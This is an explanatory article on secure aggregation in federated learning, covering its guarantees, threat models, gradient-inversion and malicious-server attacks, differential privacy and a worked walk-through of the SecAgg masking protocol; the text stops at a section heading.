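# Secure aggregation in federated learning: what it guarantees, what it costs at scale, and when a system can do without it

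## Federated learning, secure aggregation and the choice to be made

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without moving the data to one place. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model, called its update, to a central server that coordinates the training. Engineers can add secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that lets the server obtain the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update.

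McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people type, which includes passwords and private messages. Federated learning keeps the text on the phone, so an attacker who breaks into the data centre finds much less there. The team conceded that clients must still place some trust in the server, and secure aggregation is an attempt to reduce how much trust they need.

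### One training round

Training runs in rounds, often thousands of them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, break a round into five steps:

1. The server picks a cohort, the clients that will take part this time. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The cohort downloads the current model and a small training program.
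3. Each client trains the model on its own data for a while. Its update is the vector of its new model parameters minus the ones it received.
4. The server collects the updates and averages them. It may leave out slow clients once enough have reported.
5. The server adds the average to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

According to Avent and colleagues, training a model on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

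The average in step 4 is a weighted one, because a client with more data should count for more. Write $\Delta_k$ for the update of client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples it used, and $w_t$ for the model at the start of round $t$. Then the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

where both sums run over the cohort. Individual updates enter this formula only as terms of a sum. Take a toy model with one parameter and three clients, who hold 10, 30 and 60 examples and whose updates are +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2. Multiplied by the example counts, these become 5, −3 and 12. They add up to 14, and 14 divided by 100 examples moves the parameter by 0.14. A server that receives only the totals 14 and 100 takes exactly the same step as a server that sees all three clients' numbers, and endlessly many other triples would have given the same 14.

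Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, built their first protocol on this observation. Their example is again the keyboard. Many language models contain at least one parameter per word that changes only if the client typed that word, so anyone who reads a phone's update can tell which words were recently typed on it. From the sum, the server can tell that one or more people in the cohort typed a word, but not who.

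### What secure aggregation guarantees

Secure aggregation guarantees that the server, even if it colludes with a limited number of clients, learns nothing about the other clients' updates in a round beyond their sum. *DisAgg* (2026), a recent protocol, defines it in almost the same words. *SoK*, a systematic survey of the cryptographic schemes by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, calls the property "aggregator obliviousness" and traces it to earlier work on wireless sensors.

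Here, "learns nothing" means that anything the server and the clients colluding with it could feasibly work out from the protocol's messages, they could also have worked out from the sum and the colluders' own inputs. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), which set out the protocol now usually called SecAgg, proves this by simulation. It describes a program that receives only the sum and the colluders' inputs and produces a fake record of everything the server and the colluders would have seen. No feasible computation can tell the fake record from a real one. In the protocol, each client adds random numbers to its update that cancel out in the total.

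The "limited number" also matters, as does the size of the sum, because a sum over one client hides nothing. SecAgg has a threshold, the minimum number of clients that must stay to the end for the server to unmask anything. In a cohort of 300, a threshold of 151 is enough against a server that acts alone. If the server might collude with up to 99 clients, the designers have to raise the threshold to 201, and the sum then includes at least 102 clients that aren't colluding.

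Secure aggregation does not limit what the sum reveals. If one person in the cohort typed a rare surname, the total shows that somebody did. Small cohorts protect their members least. When two hospitals train together, either can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because the total is the output that everybody agreed to compute.

Secure aggregation also does not guarantee that the inputs are honest. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a client could submit double its real values, for example, and that such slight distortions would be hard to detect. Mansouri and colleagues treat the correctness of the result as a separate property, "aggregate integrity", and many protocols do not aim for it. The problem is worse with a single server, because an attacker who controls it can announce any result. *Distributed HDMM* (2025),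 a system for private statistics built on secure aggregation, therefore guarantees the confidentiality of honest clients' inputs but not a correct output if an attacker controls the server.

### Whom the clients and the server have to fear

In this literature, "the server" and "a client" each mean whoever has full control of that machine, whether legitimately or through a break-in. Most protocols start from the assumption of an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review by Google engineers, explains that this represents an attacker who can store and analyse everything that reaches the server but cannot deploy new code on it.

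A malicious server can also break the protocol, send altered models to chosen clients, or invent clients. Inventing clients, known as a Sybil attack, is an especially difficult problem for secure aggregation. Suppose a cohort of 300 contains one real phone and 299 fakes. The server knows what the fakes sent, so it can subtract their updates from the sum and recover the phone's update, even though every cryptographic step worked correctly. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore proved their stronger 2017 result by assuming either that clients can check one another's identities through an independent registry of keys, or that the server behaves honestly when it first distributes the keys. In 2024, Daly and colleagues still listed scalable defences against Sybil attacks as an open problem. Readers therefore need to know which kind of server a system's designers assumed before they can judge a claim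 that it "uses secure aggregation".

Malicious clients are a different concern because they usually target the model. Sending harmful updates is called poisoning the model. If the harm shows only on inputs the attacker chooses, the result is a backdoor. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that works well in general but labels every green car a bird. When cryptographers prove a protocol secure against malicious clients, they usually mean that cheating clients cannot uncover other people's updates. A client can follow such a protocol exactly and still submit a poisoned update.

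### Phones and institutions

How much each of these threats matters depends on who the clients are. Researchers distinguish "cross-device" systems, whose clients are phones or other small devices, from "cross-silo" systems, where they are organisations. The boundary is loose. Avent and colleagues say cross-silo systems usually have 2 to 100 organisations, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds.

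| | Phones (cross-device) | Institutions (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | Millions, up to about 10 billion | From two to dozens, sometimes hundreds |
| Taking part in a round | Typically 50 to 5,000, mostly new each time | Most or all of them |
| Dropouts | 5% or more of a cohort | Few |
| Identity | Server cannot address a particular device | Each client has a known name |
| Direct links between clients | Poorly supported; messages go through the server | Easier to set up |

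A secure aggregation protocol for phones must still work when clients drop out partway through a round. It must also let clients that don't know each other agree on secrets through the same server they are hiding their updates from. Institutions avoid most of these problems because they know each other, can sign contracts, and stay online.

On the other hand, one bad institution can do far more damage than one bad phone. An attacker with a single phone among millions may get to send only one update during training. An attacker inside one of ten hospitals can send one every round and adjust it as the model changes. That hospital also makes up a tenth of the cohort. Privacy is also fragile in small groups, as the two hospitals showed.

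### Differential privacy and norm clipping

Secure aggregation leaves the sum exposed, so designers who worry about the sum also need differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system releases. In federated learning, the limit usually applies to all of a client's data together. Roughly, training without that client should be nearly as likely to produce the released model as training with it. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close these probabilities must be. Adding or removing the client may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for rare failures. The factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 22,000 when ε = 10, so an ε of 10 guarantees almost nothing in the worst case.

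Engineers achieve such a limit in two steps. First they apply norm clipping, which scales any update vector longer than a fixed length down to that length without changing its direction. This caps what any one client can contribute. Then they add random noise large enough to blur a contribution of that size. Clipping also helps against poisoning, because an attacker can't gain extra influence by sending a very large update.

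Noise can enter at three places, and the placement decides whom the clients must trust.

In central differential privacy, the server receives the updates, clips them, sums them and adds noise to the total. Accuracy suffers least because noise is added only once for the whole cohort, but clients must trust the server to add it and not to look at the updates first.

In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect itself before anything leaves the device. The client doesn't need to trust anyone, but the total noise is much larger than when the server adds it. If protecting one client takes noise with standard deviation σ, and 1,000 clients each add that much independently, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √1,000 × σ, or about 32σ, compared with σ when the server adds it once. Local noise therefore works best with very large populations and simple statistics.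 Avent and colleagues mention a deployment at Snap with up to a billion reports.

Distributed differential privacy combines noise with secure aggregation. Each of the 1,000 clients adds noise of only about 3% of σ, too little to protect it alone, and sends the result through the secure aggregation protocol. The server sees only the sum, in which the small noises add up to the full σ. In theory, this gives the accuracy of central differential privacy without a trusted server. In practice, Daly and colleagues report that a clear performance gap remains, because the best central methods depend on careful random sampling of clients or on noise that the server coordinates across rounds, and both are hard to reproduce on distributed devices. Clients that drop out or deliberately omit their noise also weaken the protection for everyone else.

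Daly and colleagues treat secure aggregation and differential privacy as meeting separate needs, so a system may need only one of them or both. Secure aggregation minimises what the server sees while it computes a result, and differential privacy limits what the result reveals about any one person.

### The choice

Hiding updates protects honest clients from the server, but it also stops the server from checking for malicious updates, such as ones that are suspiciously long or point in a strange direction. Avent and colleagues described this tension in 2019, and *CQSA* (2026) still cites it as a limitation. A plain sum has no resistance to malicious updates. Many standard defences replace the average with something less easily swayed, such as a median, which the server cannot take without seeing the individual updates. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average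 Aggregation* (2026) assumes that clients follow the protocol, on the grounds that a single rogue participant can otherwise manipulate the result and keep the model from converging.

It is unclear how much hiding updates weakens a server's defence against malicious clients. Avent and colleagues note that well-made backdoor updates look much like honest ones, so a server that can see every update may still miss them. Some checks also work on hidden updates. For example, a client can attach a zero-knowledge proof that its update is within the permitted length, without revealing anything else about it. These proofs require extra computation and bandwidth.

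A designer has roughly five options. The first is to run a secure aggregation protocol and accept its overhead and limitations. The second is to let the server see the updates and rely on access controls and prompt deletion, which requires clients to trust the operator's staff and security. The third is to use a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the server that can prove to outsiders which program it runs, so clients can check that it only adds up their updates. This moves their trust from the operator to the hardware. The fourth is to have two separate organisations each run a server and to split every client's update between them so that neither half reveals anything on its own. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), a design for clients such as hospitals and financial institutions, privacy depends on at least one of the servers being honest. The fifth is to have each device add noise to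 its update and send the result openly, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

These options can be combined. Avent and colleagues suggest running the server's part of a cryptographic protocol inside trusted hardware, so that the updates may stay private if only one of the two protections fails.

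## Deciding what the server must not see

Both a single update and the sum of a cohort's updates can leak clients' data. How much they leak depends on the model, how the clients train and how many clients there are.

### How an update can contain the data behind it

The leak is easiest to see in a fully connected layer, one of the basic building blocks of a neural network. The layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector of biases $b$. During training, the client computes the gradient, which gives the change in the model's error $L$ for a tiny change in each parameter. If $\delta_i$ is the sensitivity of the error to the layer's $i$-th output, then

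$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i$$

Anyone who holds both the weight gradient and the bias gradient for an output can divide the first by the second to recover the layer's input. Suppose a client trains on the single example (3, 5) and the bias gradient $\delta_i$ is 0.2. The weight gradient is then (0.6, 1.0), and dividing it by 0.2 gives (3, 5) again. If this is the first layer of the network, (3, 5) is the client's raw data. After one training step, the client's update is the gradient times a constant, which cancels in the division.

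In practice, clients usually train on batches of several examples. The gradient averages over the batch, so the division returns a blend. Many networks also start with other kinds of layer, for which this division doesn't work. The attacker then has to search for the data instead, and this search is called gradient inversion. It starts from random noise and computes the gradient that this made-up example would produce on the current model. It then adjusts the example to bring that gradient closer to the client's real one, and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, the attacker looks for

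$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; d\big(\nabla L(x, y),\, g\big)$$

where $g$ is the client's gradient, $y$ is the example's label and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients.

*Deep Leakage from Gradients*, by Zhu, Liu and Han, introduced the attack in 2019, with public code that targeted small, shallow networks. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues extended it to ResNets, which are much deeper, and to sharper images. They compared only the directions of the gradients and favoured smooth images over noisy ones. Later work reported successes with large batches, and in 2022 Dimitrov and colleagues recovered data from clients that had made several training passes over it.

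### Gradient inversion on realistic models

Many of these results relied on simplified networks or idealised training. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested how well such attacks work on modern image models. They made the attack easier by having each client take a single training step, usually on a single image, and by giving the attacker the label.

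| Model | Images per batch | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution | 16 small images | Recognisable pictures |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution | 16 small images | Nothing meaningful |
| Swin-T, a modern classifier | 1 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | 2 | Almost pure noise |
| Four other modern classifiers | 1 | Noise, or faint traces of colour |
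| Three object detectors | 1 | Noise, or faint traces of colour |

In production, a phone or hospital normally takes many training steps over many examples before it sends an update, which makes it even harder to reconstruct the data. So an honest-but-curious server probably can't recover the training images from updates to large image models in their standard form.

A failed attack might only mean that the search method was poor. To check, the team drew a path from random noise to the true image and compared each step along it with ten random steps of the same length. For the three object detectors, in 88% to 97% of comparisons, at least one random step improved the gradient match more than the step toward the true image did. The gradient match therefore gives a search that starts from noise almost no guidance toward the true image.

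Small design details can reverse the result, as the two versions of ResNet-18 show. Normalisation usually rescales values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch. When clients used fixed, stored values instead, the ResNet-18 that had resisted became vulnerable, and one of the detectors became slightly vulnerable. Two modern classifiers also leaked fully after the team adapted their early layers to small images.

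Valadi and colleagues tested only one target image in each setting and excluded attackers with a generative model trained on similar images, which can help an attacker considerably. They also warn that common medical-imaging models, which are often small and work at low resolution, resemble the vulnerable cases. Several of them work at Scaleout Systems, which builds federated learning software, so they have an interest in a reassuring answer. But three independent reviews from 2025, led by Guo, Du and Carletti, also found that realistic conditions limit the attack far more than early demonstrations suggested.

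Results for images are a poor guide to simpler data. *SecFD-FL* (2026), a system that forecasts demand at electric car charging stations, includes a 300-step inversion attack on one client's gradients. The reconstructed data correlated with the true data at 0.69 on one dataset and 0.63 on the other. Even this partial recovery could matter, because load curves can show when people come and go.

Text is even less protected. With the keyboard models described earlier, the server can tell which words a person typed without gradient inversion. Larger batches and more training steps add words to the list without removing any. Recovering whole sentences is harder. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists language models among the targets of newer attacks, along with large batches and leaks that accumulate over several rounds.

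An attacker may also try to learn only whether a particular record was in the training set, which is called membership inference. This is damaging if the training set consists of, say, patients with one disease. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports that such an attack on visible updates from an image classifier was right about 60% to 70% of the time when it called a record a member. On masked updates it was right about half the time, which is no better than chance. The second figure shows only that the masks work, because the server also receives the unmasked sum and the attacker in this test didn't use it.

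*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) analyzes donors' immune cells across institutions, and its membership tests also cover the merged result. Hiding each institution's contribution doesn't by itself limit what that result reveals about a donor.

### What the sum still reveals

Summing updates across a large cohort may not hide each client's contribution. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with cohorts of 60 to 90 clients. The server knows that a client submitted one of two candidate updates and must decide which one, seeing only the sum for a single round. With a 210-parameter model trained on census records, the server could keep its error rate down to 0.5% whichever candidate the client had submitted. Its error rates were even lower with a 7,850-parameter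 model trained on handwritten digits. Raising the cohort from 60 to 90 clients barely improved privacy.

To see why, treat the other clients' updates as noise that hides the target's. Call the distance between the two candidates, measured against this noise, $\Delta$. For $\Delta = 1$, a server that balances its two kinds of error is wrong 31% of the time, and for $\Delta = 5$ it is wrong 0.6% of the time. For $n$ other clients and $d$ parameters, Ngo and colleagues estimate that in the worst case

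$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}$$

The server learns a little from each parameter, so it can learn a lot from a large model. To bring this bound down to 1, a cohort needs four times as many clients as the model has parameters, or about 31,000 for the digit model and four million for a phone model with a million parameters. Actual phone cohorts have at most a few thousand clients.

This is a severe test, though, because the server knows both candidates exactly and the researchers searched up to 5,000 possible updates for the pair that was easiest to tell apart. Two updates that differ by a single training record would usually be much closer together. The experiment therefore shows that summing updates does not guarantee privacy in the worst case, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens to an ordinary client.

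Leakage looks much smaller on average. In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much information the sum carries about one client's data. Their upper bound is roughly proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ clients. In an experiment with a small image classifier, the leak dropped below 5% of the information in a client's batch once 20 clients took part. Larger batches reduced the leak further, while more training rounds increased it.

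Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, explain how both findings can be true. If only one of four clients changes the last quarter of the model's parameters, the sum contains that part of its update in the clear. If such cases are rare, the average leak stays small, but the exposed client has no protection. A worst-case guarantee would require the other clients' updates to vary in every direction in which the target's could, which they conclude almost never happens in deep learning. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024) also concludes that aggregation alone doesn't give enough privacy.

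Sums from different rounds can leak more together than separately. Suppose each client has a number that stays the same, and the server can work out from each round's sum the total for the clients in that round. A round with Anna and Ben gives 7, a round with Ben and Carla gives 9, and a round with Anna and Carla gives 8. The only solution is 3 for Anna, 4 for Ben and 5 for Carla. Real updates change from round to round, so an attacker can't solve for them this neatly. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) therefore separates out only certain features of the updates, which is enough for a server that only watches to infer whether a particular client holds a given record. *FedAttr* (2026), a method for tracing training data to particular clients when they fine-tune a language model together, likewise gets a noisy estimate of one client's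 update from the outputs of secure aggregation alone.

These attacks need clients that return often, in changing combinations, and phones rarely return. Institutions do, but they can avoid the problem by all taking part in every round, since the sums then never separate one member from another. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a consortium of drug companies where a dishonest member could still learn that some company had trained on a certain compound, but could not tell which company as long as all of them joined every round.

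### How a malicious server gets around the cryptography

So far we have assumed that the server follows the rules. But the server also supplies the model that each client downloads, and secure aggregation doesn't check that model. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a malicious server can exploit this by sending the normal model to its target and a deliberately broken one to everyone else.

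The server disables the model using the ReLU, a function in many networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the server makes a layer's biases negative enough, every ReLU in that layer outputs zero whatever the client's data. Small changes to the layer's weights then have no effect on the error, so their gradient is zero. If 299 of 300 clients receive this altered model, the sum of the gradients for that layer is the remaining client's gradient. The attack works for any number of clients, and even a perfect protocol would not stop it, because the server receives exactly the sum it is supposed to.

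Other attacks extract single training examples, building on the division described earlier. That division normally fails on a batch because the examples are blended together, but a malicious server can prevent the blending. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2023), Boenisch and colleagues choose the weights so that some neurons respond to only one example in a batch. The other examples add nothing to those neurons' gradients, so the division returns that one example exactly.

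In the attack described in *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl et al., 2022), the server inserts an extra layer at the front of the model. Each neuron in that layer compares the same property of an image, such as its average brightness, with a slightly different cut-off. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness lies between their cut-offs. If there is only one such image, the server can recover it. Under secure aggregation, the whole cohort acts as one large batch, so the attack still works but needs more neurons. The server can send every client the same model, so clients wouldn't detect the attack by comparing copies.

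*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) describes several related attacks. In one, Chu and colleagues alter a language model to amplify the updates linked to chosen keywords, which lets the server recover text such as credit card numbers. The server may also control how clients train. In *FedCVESA* (2026), it adds a term to the training objective that makes the target's model store private examples in selected parameters. It then shields those parameters from the usual averaging and reads the examples from them.

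An attacker can also bypass the cryptography by surrounding one real client with fakes, as in the previous section's cohort of one phone and 299 fakes. Google asks each device running its Gboard keyboard for a token showing that the device runs genuine software. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) says this protects against botnets. But an internal Google service checks the tokens, so they don't protect against an attacker who controls Google's servers. The protocol itself must also guard against a malicious server lying about which clients dropped out.

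### Checking the model and protecting single parameters

Clients could refuse suspicious models. To detect them, clients can compare copies with one another, which exposes Pasquini's attack, or look for odd weights and extra layers. Valadi and colleagues cite evidence that clients can detect such tampering, and they treat it as a separate, manageable threat. Suimon and colleagues are more sceptical. Comparing copies fails when the server sends everyone the same altered model, and it makes no sense in systems that deliberately give clients different models. Proving cryptographically that the server computed the model correctly takes a lot of computation. On a phone, the company that runs the server usually also writes the checking software, and Daly and colleagues note that some of this client software is closed source.

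Suimon's team instead changes what the server can unmask. Ordinary secure aggregation protects an update as a whole, so a parameter that only one client changed appears in the sum as that client's exact value. Per-element secure aggregation reveals a parameter's total only if at least $t$ clients changed it. The team built it on Flamingo, a secure aggregation protocol in which a small group of users, called decryptors, helps the server remove the masks. A round has four steps:

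1. Each client sets very small values in its update to zero and lists the positions of the rest.
2. It adds an extra mask at those positions, which the decryptors can recompute.
3. The decryptors count the clients at each position. They release the masks only for positions that reach the threshold.
4. The server removes these masks and reads the totals. All other positions stay scrambled.

If the server forges the lists to inflate a count, the decryptors release masks that don't match the ones in the sum, so the server still can't read the total. Pasquini's attack fails because the count at the target's positions is one.

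In a simulation with 256 clients, 40 decryptors and five million parameters, the team protected the tenth of the model that they expect attackers to target. Compared with plain Flamingo, each round took 1.6 more seconds of computation for a user who acted as both client and decryptor, and 6 more seconds for the server. Traffic rose by 21% for the user and 7% for the server. Protecting 40% of the model multiplied the user's computing time by up to 6.4 and the server's by up to 2.9. Accuracy on handwritten digits hardly changed when all clients held similar data. When each client held only two of the ten digits and $t$ was 20 or 30, accuracy fell by up to five percentage points.

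The defence has a serious gap, because the server learns which positions each client changed. Suimon and colleagues consider the risk of reconstructing data from these positions small, but concede that they can reveal sensitive properties of the data. For a keyboard model, they can reveal which words a user typed, which secure aggregation was meant to hide. Fake clients also count toward the threshold. The designers raise the threshold to allow for a fixed share of fake clients, but a server that adds more than that share defeats the defence.

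### Noise that the clients add together

Only deliberately added noise gives the sum a worst-case guarantee. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small share of that noise. If clients clip their updates to length $C$, replacing one client's update with another changes the sum by at most $2C$. If the combined noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every parameter, the $\Delta$ from Ngo's test can't exceed $2C/\sigma$, however large the model is. With $\sigma = 2C$, $\Delta$ is at most 1, and a server that makes both kinds of error at the same rate guesses wrong at least 31% of the time.

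Each of 1,000 clients then adds noise of only about $0.06C$ per parameter, but the total noise is large compared with the total update. For a model with a million parameters, the summed noise has a length of about $2{,}000C$, while the 1,000 updates can add up to at most $1{,}000C$. Much of the noise cancels over many rounds, but designers still have a strong reason to use less. The protection also weakens each time a client returns. After a client has taken part in 16 rounds, the bound on $\Delta$ has grown from 1 to 4, and the server could be wrong as little as 2% of the time.

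Google used secure aggregation and jointly added noise to train the models for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which words a user wants to select. Daly and colleagues report that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal privacy guarantee, because the system couldn't draw its cohorts at random. When a server picks cohorts at random, an attacker can't be sure that a given phone took part, so the same noise gives a stronger guarantee. But phones become available only when they are idle and charging. Google therefore planted made-up secrets in the training data and checked whether the models had memorised them, a test that can find leaks but can't prove there are none.

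Google gets the formal guarantee for its keyboard models from noise that the server adds and coordinates across rounds, so the guarantee holds only if the server adds that noise. More than thirty of these models have an ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The lower value is a strong guarantee, but the upper one allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of almost 900,000.

Zhang, Ramage and colleagues report that in June 2023 Google launched its first keyboard model that combined this central noise with secure aggregation and a little noise from each phone. They describe the phones' noise as an extra layer of protection, even against a malicious server, but that protection is weak. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2023), Boenisch and colleagues surround the target with fake clients that add no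 noise. In a cohort of 300 with 299 fakes, the only noise left is the target's own share, about 6% of the intended $\sigma$. This raises a $\Delta$ of 1 to about 17, and the server is practically never wrong.

### A test for a particular system

Four questions, taken in order, settle most cases.

1. **Does the operator already hold the clients' data?** If it does, and may keep it, hiding the updates from it protects nobody.

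2. **Could one update harm somebody if a stranger read it?** For text models, small medical models and simple tables of records, assume that it could. For a large image model whose clients train for many steps on large batches, reconstruction is unlikely, but the designers should attack their own model before relying on this. They should test for membership as well as reconstruction.

3. **Who might read the updates, and could that person also change the server's code?** Google's system doesn't log individual updates, and it limits access through permissions, approval by several people and code review. If clients accept such promises, the operator can manage without secure aggregation. If they worry about an intruder or employee who can read the server's memory, they need it. If they worry about someone who can deploy new code, they also need protection against altered models and fake clients,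 or hardware that proves which program the server runs.

4. **Would the sum be safe to show?** Two Swedish healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy regulator concluded that one participant might reconstruct the other's data from the model weights, and the project was not extended. Secure aggregation wouldn't have solved this, since either of two participants can subtract its own update from the sum. Larger groups have more room for judgement. The drug companies considered the remaining risk acceptable once they had combined secure aggregation with legal controls. *FPLIER* (2026), a system for biomedical data, also goes without added noise and relies on experiments to find settings that appear safe. Anyone who needs a guarantee for every client, including the most unusual one, has to add noise.

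## Running the protocol step by step

SecAgg hides each update with random numbers, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the rest of the protocol to handle clients that drop out and a server that carries every message between clients.

### Masks that cancel

SecAgg works on whole numbers, so each client first converts its update by limiting every parameter to a fixed range and rounding it to one of a fixed number of steps. Flower Labs' *SecAggWorkflow*, part of an open-source federated learning framework, limits parameters to between −8 and 8 by default and divides that range into about four million steps. For the weighted average, each client also sends its number of training examples as an extra masked entry.

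The clients and the server then calculate modulo a fixed number $R$, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. With $R = 32$, 34 becomes 2 and −22 becomes 10. The wrapping lets a mask hide a value completely, because if a client adds a random number from 0 to 31, every result from 0 to 31 is equally likely, whatever the original value.

Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 11. Each pair agrees on a random mask: 9 for clients 1 and 2, 20 for clients 1 and 3, and 13 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

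| Client | Value | Masks | Sent to the server (modulo 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +9, +20 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | −9, +13 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | −20, −13 | 10 |

The server adds 2, 11 and 10 and gets 23, which is also 5 + 7 + 11. Any other three values with the same total could have produced the same three messages under different masks, so the server learns only the total.

In general, if client $u$ holds the vector $x_u$ and shares the mask $p_{u,v}$ with client $v$, it sends

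$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} p_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} p_{u,v} \pmod R$$

### Agreeing on masks through the server

A mask has one entry for every entry in the update, so if clients exchanged whole masks, each client in a cohort of 300 would send or receive 299 vectors the size of its update. SecAgg avoids this by having each pair of clients agree on a short secret number, called a seed, which both expand into the same mask.

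They agree on the seed through Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard way for two parties to create a shared secret even if an eavesdropper reads all their messages. In a toy version with the public numbers 5 and 23, client 1 keeps 6 secret and publishes $5^6$, which is 8 modulo 23. Client 2 keeps 7 secret and publishes $5^7$, which is 17. Client 1 then computes $17^6$ and client 2 computes $8^7$, and both get 12. The server passes on the 8 and the 17 but never receives either exponent. With numbers this small it could try every exponent, but no practical method is publicly known for finding the exponents at the key sizes real systems use.

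A pseudorandom generator then expands the seed into a long sequence of numbers. The same seed always produces the same sequence, and without the seed no feasible computation can tell the sequence from truly random numbers. Two phones that share a 256-bit seed can therefore each produce the same mask, with millions of entries, without sending any of it.

Every client still needs to share a seed with every other client, which makes 44,850 pairs in a cohort of 300. *DisAgg* identifies this all-to-all pairing as SecAgg's major drawback, and several more efficient protocols use fewer pairs.

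### When a client drops out

Suppose client 3 disappears before it sends its value. The server has only 2 and 11, which add up to 13. This total still contains the masks that clients 1 and 2 share with client 3. The masks, 20 and 13, add up to 33, or 1 modulo 32. Once the server has this value, it subtracts 1 from the total and gets 12, the sum of 5 and 7.

The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they share with client 3. But if client 2 then drops out too, the server needs another recovery phase, and in the worst case it needs about as many phases as there are clients. In Ács and Castelluccia's earlier protocol for smart meters, published in 2011, survivors replied with the total of their leftover masks. If another one dropped out during this recovery, the protocol could not continue.

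SecAgg prepares for dropouts with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into $n$ shares. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the secret, and fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. For $t = 2$, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on the line. For example, if the secret is 6 and the randomly chosen slope is 20, the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 26, 9 and 29, modulo 37. Two points determine the line, so anyone who holds the shares 26 and 9 can calculate 2 × 26 − 9 = 43, which is 6 modulo 37. Someone with only one point could draw a line from it to any possible secret. Larger thresholds use curves of higher degree instead of a line.

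Before sending its masked update, each client splits the secret key it uses to derive its pairwise masks into shares and gives one to every client in the cohort. If a client drops out, any $t$ of the remaining clients can help the server rebuild its key. The server already has everyone's public keys, so it can then compute all of the missing client's pairwise masks.

### Why each client also needs a private mask

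This recovery can expose a client's private value. Suppose client 3 was only slow, and its masked value of 10 arrives just after the server has rebuilt its key. The server now knows the masks 20 and 13, so it can add them back to get 10 + 20 + 13 = 43, which is 11 modulo 32. That is client 3's private value, and the server has recovered it without breaking any rule. A malicious server could do the same to any client on purpose by pretending that the client had dropped out.

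Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add a second mask that it shares with nobody. It draws a random private seed $b_u$, expands it with the pseudorandom generator, written PRG, and sends

$$y_u = x_u + \text{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} \text{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v < u} \text{PRG}(s_{u,v}) \pmod R$$

where $s_{u,v}$ is the seed that $u$ and $v$ share. The client also splits $b_u$ into shares and hands them out together with the shares of its mask key.

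In the example, let the private masks be 6, 17 and 25. The clients now send 8, 28 and 3, which the server can handle in three ways:

- If all three clients survive, the server gets a total of 7 modulo 32. It learns the private masks, which add up to 16, and subtracts them: 7 − 16 = −9, or 23.
- If client 3 drops out before sending its value, the server has 8 + 28, which is 4. It subtracts the survivors' private masks of 6 and 17 and then the leftover pairwise masks, which came to 1. The result is −20, or 12.
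- If the server has client 3's value but pretends it dropped, it can compute 3 + 20 + 13, which is 4. This is still 11 plus the private mask of 25, and without that mask the 4 could stand for any value.

If the server learned both of client 3's secrets, it could recover that client's update, 11. To prevent this, each honest survivor reveals only one kind of share for each client. If the client's masked update arrived, the survivor gives the server a share of the client's private seed. Otherwise, it gives a share of the client's mask key.

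### The five stages

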